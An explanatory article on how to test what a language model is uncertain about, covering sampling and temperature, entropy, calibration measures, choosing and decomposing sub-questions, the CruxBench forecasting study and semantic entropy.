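# Operational tests of what a language model is uncertain about

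## What it means for a language model to be uncertain about a sub-question

A large language model answers a question by extending its text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so a reader cannot judge them by their tone. Uncertainty quantification research looks for better signs of whether an answer is right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers in the field, 146 of which test a method by how well its score predicts whether the answer is correct.

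A model's final answer usually depends on its answers to other questions. Suppose someone asks a model whether the composer of the opera *Rusalka* was still alive when the First World War began. To answer this target question, the model needs the composer's name, the year he died and the year the war began. The questions that ask for these facts are sub-questions. A decomposition is the set of sub-questions together with their dependencies, such as needing the composer's name before looking up the year he died. A model may be certain about one sub-question and uncertain about another, and its final answer does not show which. To find out, a tester can ask the model a sub-question many times, supply the answer to a sub-question and see whether the final answer changes, ask the model how confident it is, or examine the numbers inside the network. These procedures do not all measure the same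 thing, because "uncertain" has several workable senses.

### From a prompt to an answer distribution

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, follow a single step of the process. The network reads the text so far and computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

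pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125, so the highest-scoring token has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125 = 0.637.

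A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the leading token in the example comes up about 64 times in 100. The chosen token is added to the text, the network computes new scores, and this repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. One early draw can therefore determine much of the reply. Once the decoder has drawn the first token of one composer's name, the rest of the name follows, and so does whatever the model goes on to write about that composer.

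Ask the same question many times under sampling and the replies form an answer distribution, the record of how often each distinct answer turns up. Its spread has a standard measure, entropy:

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit, four equally likely answers have two, and an answer that comes up every time has zero. If a model names Antonín Dvořák as the composer of *Rusalka* in 14 of 20 samples and Alexander Dargomyzhsky in the other 6, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.88 bits. (Counting "Dvořák" and "Antonín Dvořák" as one answer gives what researchers call semantic entropy.)

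Changing the temperature changes this number even though the model stays the same. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, and a higher one narrows them. The table below shows the effect on Hydari and Iqbal's four tokens, and its last column gives the entropy calculated from their scores.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
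| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

Two testers could correctly report entropies of 0.69 bits and 1.78 bits for the same model and prompt if they used different temperatures, so an entropy figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software decodes greedily instead, which reduces the answer distribution to a single answer however close the runner-up was. Even then, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, identical prompts can produce different replies on a commercial service, because other users' requests share the same batch, rounding differs slightly between runs, and the provider may have changed the model version. With everything fixed, the network computes the same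 probabilities every time, so some of the variation a tester records may come from the servers.

Testers cannot choose the temperature on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities when reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only value that model accepts. On these models, testers can still count answers at the provider's fixed setting. A reasoning model also samples a long series of tokens before it answers, so the count for each answer combines all the reasoning paths that lead to it.

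### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and chance

Spread can come from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, the standard division that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge reduces it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and would remain whatever the model learned. Their example is a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but have little trust in that figure because they have too little data.

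For language models, researchers count ambiguity as aleatoric too. Bakman, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question allows them. For example, Dargomyzhsky wrote an opera called *Rusalka* in the 1850s and Dvořák wrote another around 1900, so a model that alternates between the two names when asked who composed *Rusalka* may know both operas. If the model gives 1866, 1869 and 1871 as the year of Dargomyzhsky's death, its uncertainty is epistemic, because it doesn't know that he died in 1869.

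There is a formula for separating the two. It treats the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, as themselves uncertain:

H[y | x] = E_θ( H[y | x, θ] ) + I[y ; θ | x]

Here x is the question and y the answer. The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy within each plausible version of the model, which counts as aleatoric, and the last term is the disagreement between versions, which counts as epistemic. For example, if one of two equally plausible versions always answers "Dvořák" and the other always answers "Dargomyzhsky", the pooled answers split evenly and the total is one bit, all of it epistemic. If each version instead gives each name half the time, the pooled answers split the same way, but the whole bit is aleatoric.

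The formula is of little practical use here. As Liang and colleagues note, it requires a distribution over parameters, but a large language model has far too many parameters, and providers often withhold them. A tester with a single model has a single θ and cannot compute the disagreement term. Under the formula, all the spread then counts as aleatoric, even when it clearly arises because the model never learned a fact.

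The boundary also depends on what the question includes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of object that overlap when an observer measures one feature but can be separated when the observer measures a second, so uncertainty that looked irreducible turns out to be reducible. Adding the word "Czech" before "opera" similarly reduces the uncertainty about *Rusalka*. The distinction is still useful for asking whether a clearer question or a missing fact would shrink the spread.

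### Uncertainty and confidence

Liang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which many papers treat as opposites. The distinction affects what a test can show. They use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of the model's possible outputs. Nobody can look up how spread out those outputs should be when the model is asked who composed *Rusalka*. They use "confidence" to mean the belief that a particular answer is right, which can be scored once someone checks the answer.

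*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the capital of France to illustrate the difference between uncertainty and confidence. Uncertainty depends on the whole distribution over possible answers, such as Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, while confidence in "Paris" is the probability of that one answer. Two models could both give Paris a probability of 0.6 but differ in their uncertainty. If the first puts the remaining 0.4 on Lyon, its entropy is 0.97 bits. If the second spreads the 0.4 evenly over eight other cities, its entropy is 2.17 bits. A tester deciding what to check next would learn much more from the first model.

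A model can also be highly confident when it answers a question that has no settled answer to mark its response against. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence.

### Four meanings of "the model is uncertain about X"

In most papers, a language model is uncertain about a sub-question if its answers vary when it is asked the sub-question repeatedly. For example, a tester asks who composed *Rusalka* in twenty new conversations and computes the entropy of the answers. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals or knowledge of the right answer.

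Someone who cares about the target question may instead call the model uncertain about X when learning X would change its conclusion. In the *Rusalka* example, the model has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the composer's name, but Dvořák died in 1904 and Dargomyzhsky in 1869, so the composer was dead by 1914 whichever name the model settles on. If the target question were whether the composer was alive in 1900, the answer would depend on the name. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for defining uncertainty in general this way, relative to a final decision and the loss from getting it wrong. The corresponding quantity is the value of information, the average fall in entropy about the target question from learning the answer to X. Developers care about this too. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when further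 input could materially change the result.

A third reading defines the model's uncertainty by what the model states, such as "I think", "I'm not completely confident", or a figure of 70% when a user asks for one. This stated confidence is easy to collect, but the model generates it token by token like the rest of its text, and can produce a hedge from a learned pattern of wording just as it can produce a fluent mistake.

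Finally, the phrase can mean that the model's internal state encodes doubt. The network computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, as it turns a prompt into scores. A small classifier trained on these states, called a probe, can sometimes detect whether an answer is likely to be wrong.

An example from Liang and colleagues shows that these meanings of uncertainty can disagree. They asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a mathematics question and sampled its answers. The samples agreed with one another but were wrong. The model was certain as measured by variation in its answers, but its hidden state lay close to the direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty. They offer the values as an illustration, so the example shows only that such disagreement is possible.

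Larger models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Anthropic's Sonnet, drawing three more samples for each. All three samples repeated the error in four of the nine DeepSeek cases and two of the eight Sonnet cases, including one about the origin of the ambulance. A test that looks only for variation between samples would miss these errors, though the proportions are very rough because the audit covered only 17 errors.

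A model's wording can also suggest uncertainty when its answers are consistent. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze that won't come. Across samples, the model consistently picked the correct option, looking into sunlight, but used phrases such as "not completely confident". A tester who relied on those hedges would have wrongly marked the answer as uncertain.

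More often the stated confidence is too high. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the models' own token probabilities. The worst failures came when those probabilities were widely spread, which is when a warning would have been most useful. The models were weak, answering only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Small models can state such uniform confidence that the figure carries almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites models of three to nine billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

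The probability of an answer's tokens and the model's stated confidence can diverge within one conversation. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) recorded 172 cases out of 200 in which the token probability rose after a follow-up message but the stated confidence did not. In 51 of those cases, the stated confidence fell. The pattern did not carry over to other model families, and Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction. A relation between two kinds of uncertainty in one model therefore may not hold in another.

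### Scoring confidence against an answer key

Once someone has marked a model's answers right or wrong, they can grade the confidence scores attached to them, whether those scores came from a stated percentage, the share of samples that agree, or a probe. Three measures are common. In an example with ten answers, five have a confidence of 0.9 and five have a confidence of 0.6, and three answers in each group are right.

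AUROC asks whether the ranking is any good. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 of them and the lower in 6, and the remaining 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, which is the same as guessing, while a perfect ranking scores 1.

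Expected calibration error asks whether the numbers mean what they seem to mean, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin m, and weights the gap by the number of answers nₘ in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

In the 0.9 bin the accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. In the 0.6 bin the gap is zero. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

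The Brier score averages the squared distance between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The penalty for an answer given at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 0.6, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 0.03 + 1.62 + 0.48 + 0.72 = 2.85, so the score, which is their average, is 0.285. Lower is better, and a model that gave 0.5 to every answer would have scored 0.25. The two wrong answers at 0.9 account for more than half of the total.

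The measures can disagree sharply. If all ten answers get a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because a constant score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the six right answers get 0.95 and the four wrong ones get 0.90, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the average confidence of 0.93 is far above the accuracy of 0.6. Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that test against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Scores from those 81 papers may rank answers well, but readers have no grounds for treating a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

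## Choosing which sub-questions to test

A tester first needs a list of sub-questions. The tests won't detect the model's uncertainty about any point missing from that list.

### What makes a sub-question testable

A good sub-question has an answer that someone can check, such as "In what year did Dvořák die?" A tester can check "Was Dvořák in good health in his later years?" only after deciding what counts as good health. Questions that look precise can also be hard to check. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had models write yes-or-no sub-questions about future events, then examined 50 that a separate model could not settle from news reports. Half depended on data that was unavailable or not detailed enough, such as a business's revenue on a single day. Another 18% had deadlines that passed before the event or the data release. The remaining 32% were about things that are hard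 to observe, such as whether at least two women would appear on *Time* covers in a given period, where confirming a no requires checking every cover.

A sub-question's wording also must not give away the answer to another sub-question. A tester who asks when Dvořák died has already told the model who composed *Rusalka*. The model may answer 1904 every time, and the tester would miss its doubt about who the composer is. To avoid this, a prompt in *EfficientRAG* (2024), which describes a system for answering questions from documents, limits each sub-question to information from the original question and the answers it depends on. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle by leaving blanks, as in "In what city was ___ born?" A program fills the blank with the model's own earlier answer and sends the result as a new query,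 so the model sees neither the target question nor the other steps.

Some questions give away an answer less obviously, by taking it for granted. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the example "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" The question assumes that there was an Oscar in 1928, but the first ceremony took place in 1929. They have a model split it into three questions: whether there was an Oscar that year, whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film that was. When models checked claims against evidence, rewriting questions this way raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over ordinary decomposition on biomedical claims, and lowered it under two of three prompts on claims from Wikipedia. The method is still useful for testing uncertainty, because a tester who asks only which film won cannot see whether the model doubts that there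 was an award at all.

Finally, the answer to a sub-question should be able to change the conclusion. The value of information measures this, but calculating it requires measurements the tester does not have yet. A rough check is to list the plausible answers and work out the conclusion under each. In the *Rusalka* example, the composer's name fails this check when the target question is about the First World War. The prompt that Dai and colleagues gave their models adds two useful rules. It discourages questions whose answers are already nearly certain, and it forbids restating the target question with an earlier deadline. A restatement would nearly always bear on the conclusion, but it would not help locate the source of the doubt.

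### Decompositions that people have checked

The most careful source of sub-questions is a decomposition that people have written or verified. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,315 questions that take many facts to answer, such as which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients. Experienced crowd workers wrote the steps, other workers answered them from Wikipedia, and the researchers reviewed the results. The researchers corrected 14% of the decompositions, mainly because the notation was wrong or a sub-question had no answer in Wikipedia. Even after a second round of checks, 4.5% of the intermediate questions could not be answered from Wikipedia.

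A decomposition with few steps can produce many sub-questions, because a step that asks for each prizewinner's birthplace repeats for every winner. The questions in this set average 5.1 steps but 66.5 intermediate questions. Sampling each intermediate question twenty times would take about 1,330 queries per target question. Wolfson and colleagues note that a question can have several valid decompositions, some finer than others. "When did the composer of *Rusalka* die?" can be kept as one sub-question or split into two, and only the split version shows whether the model is uncertain about the composer's name or the date of death.

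Madhwal and colleagues manually verified decompositions for 1,433 questions, so correct answers to all the sub-questions must lead to the correct final answer. If the model goes wrong while following the steps, the tester can rule out the plan and attribute the error to a fact or to the execution. But the model may reach its answer another way. In some cases it answered the target question correctly when asked directly, yet failed on the intermediate facts. Uncertainty about a verified sub-question therefore does not prove that the model's conclusion depends on that sub-question.

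### Decompositions that the model writes

Few questions come with a verified decomposition, so testers often ask a model to write one. Most of the steps are valid. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), which studies how models turn questions into database queries, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 258 sub-questions for 82 questions, and human annotators judged 250 of them valid. The invalid ones affected six questions, so 93% of the decompositions had no invalid step. A set of valid steps can still be incomplete or in the wrong order. Madhwal and colleagues judged whether whole decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B kept the meaning and structure of the original question, and 103 of 120 (86%) did.

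The number of sub-questions a model lists may not reflect how many the question needs. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that prompted a model for at most five sub-questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine several facts, the model wrote exactly five 98.6% of the time, although about two-thirds of the questions need only two supporting facts. The number of sub-questions had almost no correlation with the number of facts needed. A search system benefits from searching broadly, but a tester has to remove the superfluous sub-questions.

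A simple way to check a list of sub-questions for gaps is to give a model only the intermediate steps and their answers, without the original question, and see whether it can produce the final answer. In *STaD* (2026), the model succeeded for 99% of the decompositions in two of the three datasets and for 88% in the third, a set of school mathematics problems. Success shows that the steps are sufficient together, but not that each one is needed, since a list whose last step already contains the final answer would also pass.

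Human review can be too lenient for choosing which sub-questions to test. The procedure in *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) discards a decomposition if any annotator considers fewer than 60% of its sub-questions valid. Under that rule alone, a decomposition could pass with two invalid sub-questions out of five, and a tester might then measure a model's uncertainty about something irrelevant.

A model also writes its list of sub-questions from the same knowledge it uses to answer. If it has never learned that two composers wrote an opera called *Rusalka*, it is unlikely to list "Which *Rusalka*?"

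### Points on which sampled answers disagree

Sampling the target question several times can turn up candidate sub-questions that aren't on any list. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each question, along with the model's explanations. They kept the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89 bits. The 14-to-6 split over the composer of *Rusalka* has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it would have fallen just below their cutoff.

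A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then read all ten answers. The prompt attributed them to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model had to decide whether the answers differed because the question was unclear, because Tom lacked knowledge, or both. If Tom lacked knowledge, it also had to name the missing fact or concept.

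One question was about which energy changes occur when someone turns on a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The second model's explanation was that some answers did not account for the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. A tester can therefore use the sub-question "In what form does a battery store energy?" Another question was about the prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who then took over. Here the second model attributed the disagreement to the question, which a tester can fix by specifying a date.

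Nan and colleagues had no record of the true causes of disagreement, so they checked the second model's labels indirectly. They clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. If the labels are right, clarification should help most with the questions labelled ambiguous. Entropy did fall most for those questions, but the differences were modest. For Llama3-8B on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, it fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on school science questions, the figures were 28% and 24%. Entropy would fall somewhat even without clarification, because questions chosen for unusually high entropy in one batch of ten answers tend to score lower in the next.

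They checked the named concepts by searching the web for a passage about each one and putting it before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on its high-entropy questions rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. When o1-mini wrote the passage instead, accuracy rose much less, from 36% to 50% in physics and from 34.9% to 35.3% in chemistry. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the search found, which makes it weaker evidence that the second model had identified the right gap in knowledge.

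The named concept can also be too broad to test. For a problem about the acidity of a mixture, the second model named "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions". The wrong answers contained several mistakes, including confusing moles with concentration, picking the wrong limiting reagent and making arithmetic errors. A tester would need a separate sub-question for each.

Sampling also cannot reveal a point that the model always resolves the same way. *CLAIM* (2026) compares repeated sampling from one model with single answers from several models, as ways to find requests that need clarification. On one benchmark, 88% of requests needed it. Repeated sampling flagged 34% of requests, and the mix of models flagged 73%. On another, half needed it, and the two methods flagged 31% and 61%, so the mix flagged too many. These totals don't show whether either method flagged the right requests.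 Using several models helps to find candidates, but disagreement among them is not evidence that the model under test is uncertain.

### CruxBench and decisive questions

A tester might instead ask the model which sub-question would settle the main question. CruxBench measures how well models do this for forecasts. Dai and colleagues took 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a "yes" bet serves as a probability. They call a sub-question a crux if its answer would shift that probability.

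Each question was assigned a random 30-day window after the start of September 2025. Eight models, with web search turned off, each received up to ten news articles from before the window and wrote one crux that should resolve within the window. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the news for each crux's answer and the time it became public, and another model checked the times. People checked a sample by hand and agreed with the recorded answer and time in 92.6% of cases.

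The score compares p, the average "yes" price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved, with p′, the average in the 24 hours after:

score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero if the price stays the same and grows as the price moves further. A crux that nobody can resolve also scores zero. The average score over many cruxes estimates the value of information, as long as the price moves are unpredictable.

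One of the 293 questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the sub-question of whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by November 15. On October 25 the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 0.24 to about 0.43. The rounded prices give a score of 0.43 × 0.841 − 0.57 × 0.415 = 0.125 bits, and the exact prices gave 0.135. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated almost the same sub-question but required that a suspect be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted, so this sub-question scored only 0.002. Llama-3.1-8B's sub-question was whether the authorities would recover any of the jewels by November 15, which nearly restates the target question, and it scored almost zero.

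In the example, the arrests moved the price towards 0.5, so the entropy of the forecast rose from 0.80 to 0.99 bits. A score based on the fall in entropy would have been negative even though the news was useful, which is why the score uses the KL divergence instead. Over a large enough sample the two scores should have the same average, but the KL divergence is usually less noisy when the price moves are small.

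| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | 95% interval | Cruxes resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 | 92.5% |
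| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | – |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | – |

Random timing is the average score over every hour in the window, which is the expected score of a crux that resolves at a random time. The best moment in hindsight is the hour with the largest price move. No model could reliably match the score at that hour, because some of the largest moves come from noise or events nobody could foresee. Still, the best model reached only about an eighth of that score.

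The scores rise with general ability, with a correlation of 0.90 between a model's score and an index of its results on other benchmarks. The evidence that any model beats random timing is weaker, because only the top three did so at the usual 5% level, and that was without correcting for having tested eight models. When Dai and colleagues scored the same cruxes by the fall in entropy, Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to fourth and no model was significantly better than random timing. An effect is hard to detect partly because 64% of the cruxes resolved as "no" when nothing had happened by the deadline, which gave traders little to react to. Other news in the same two days can also move the price.

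Another test did not depend on how the market reacted. Three smaller models forecast each target question twice, once from the news articles alone and once with a crux and its eventual answer added. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176 and their AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.730. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, though not all improved the AUROC. Dai and colleagues deliberately let the forecasters see these future answers to isolate how much knowing the answer helped.

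CruxBench measures whether models can name decisive questions, not what they are unsure of. Its score uses the market's probabilities, so a model could be certain that the police would arrest someone and still earn a high score for asking whether they would. A crux is a good candidate for the third criterion because its answer could change the conclusion, but the tester still has to find out whether the model is uncertain about it.

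### Noticing a gap and identifying it

Forecasting questions have no agreed list of the facts that would settle them, but most of the 5,251 problems built for *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) do. The problems come from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and each leaves out some of the facts needed to answer it. For example, suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers is enough to identify it, whichever it is. The smallest number of facts that is sure to settle a problem is called k, which is three in this example.

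In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing. They answered "none" in only 0.6% of cases when asked how many facts they needed. But they gave the right number less than half the time when k was two or more, and at k = 2 they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They were even worse at identifying which facts they needed. No model picked the exact set more than 40% of the time at k = 2 or 20% at k = 3, and telling them k helped only a little. Models solved the problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so the reasoning itself was not the obstacle.

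In the logic problems, models whose written reasoning mentioned the relevant facts in the first turn were more likely to ask for one of those facts after a bad first question, and more likely to end up with enough information. Acknowledging that information was missing made almost no difference. A tester should therefore give little weight to a general remark such as "I would need more information", and more to one that names a specific fact. The comparison is imperfect because these problems withhold facts from the prompt, while a tester is usually looking for facts that the model never learned.

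Order matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In problems based on medical guidelines, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic decides which examination should follow. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they collected every necessary fact. A poor first question did less damage in the logic problems, where models that asked for a relevant fact with their second question did nearly as well as those that started correctly. The gap was at most five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. These results favour building the list of sub-questions in rounds, testing a few candidates first and using the results to choose the next ones.

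## Asking the sub-question many times

A tester can ask the model each sub-question many times and see how much the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought this method into wide use. The researchers wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

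### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and all other settings. Start a new conversation for each sample, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.
2. Collect the answers. Farquhar and colleagues took ten at a temperature of 1 and asked for one brief but complete sentence each time.
3. Group the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches.
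4. Count the answers in each group, divide by the total and apply the entropy formula.

Two answers match if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison has to include the question, because "1869" alone is not a statement. As an answer to "In what year did Alexander Dargomyzhsky die?", it means the same as "He died in 1869." A small classifier trained to recognise entailment can make the comparison, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires it to give entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. A general-purpose model can also do this. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters.

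Suppose ten samples of the Dargomyzhsky question give 1869 six times, 1866 three times and 1871 once. The semantic entropy is

H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.30 bits

Papers that use natural logarithms would report the same result as 0.90. To make results from different sample sizes comparable, *Evaluating Escalation Signals* divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives 0.39 here. This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the same even split between two answers then scores 0.30 with ten samples and 0.23 with twenty.

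The main version of the method in the *Nature* article weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version that only counts answers performed about as well, so a tester loses little when the provider withholds those probabilities.

### What a small sample misses

If the model gives an answer 10% of the time, the chance that it appears in none of ten samples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence of certainty than they look. If the model gave other answers 26% of the time, ten samples would still all agree about once in twenty tries.

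| Samples | Chance of missing a 10% answer | Share of other answers that unanimous samples cannot rule out (95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |

Missing answers make the entropy estimate too low on average. If the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the true entropy is 1.30 bits, but samples of ten give an average of 1.13. *SENECA* (2026) calls the count-based version a plug-in estimate, because it puts the observed shares straight into the formula, and compares it with estimators that correct for unseen answers. A tester who ranks sub-questions by entropy should therefore give little weight to a difference of a tenth of a bit.

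### Temperature and number of samples

The entropy depends on the temperature as well as on the model, so a tester needs a temperature at which the answers vary when the model is uncertain but not otherwise.

Researchers usually choose the temperature by checking how well the entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) did this for tasks in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the AUROC by up to 0.04, but the gain disappeared at higher temperatures. For questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found the best results between 0.8 and 1.0. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that low temperatures understate uncertainty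 and high ones add unrelated noise, but its own results at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 show no steady trend.

Testers should mark as right or wrong an answer from the same samples they use to calculate the entropy. Many studies instead mark a separate answer, generated greedily or at a very low temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compared this with marking the most probable group of sampled answers and found that the AUROC was higher overall for the sampled answers. Adjusting the temperature improved the AUROC under both approaches.

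More samples help up to a point. In the function-calling tests, going from 10 to 30 samples raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples did no better. In the image tests, results improved most between 5 samples and 15 or 20. These plateaus show how many samples are enough to rank a large set of questions. A tester estimating how the model's answers divide on a single sub-question can't average over other questions, so the error rates in the table above still apply.

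Five samples can be enough for a coarse warning that an answer may be wrong. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) took five samples at a temperature of 0.7 from four OpenAI and Anthropic models, on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions. When all five samples agreed, the answer was wrong 9.5% of the time (40 of 421 cases). When they disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time (61 of 99). Repeated sampling cannot detect the 40 stable errors, where all five samples agreed on a wrong answer.

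### Deciding which answers match

The grouping step can make a model look more uncertain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the procedure put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. The same could happen with Dargomyzhsky if two of the six correct answers included the full date of death. The groups would then contain 4, 2, 3 and 1 answers, and the entropy would rise from 1.30 to 1.85 bits.

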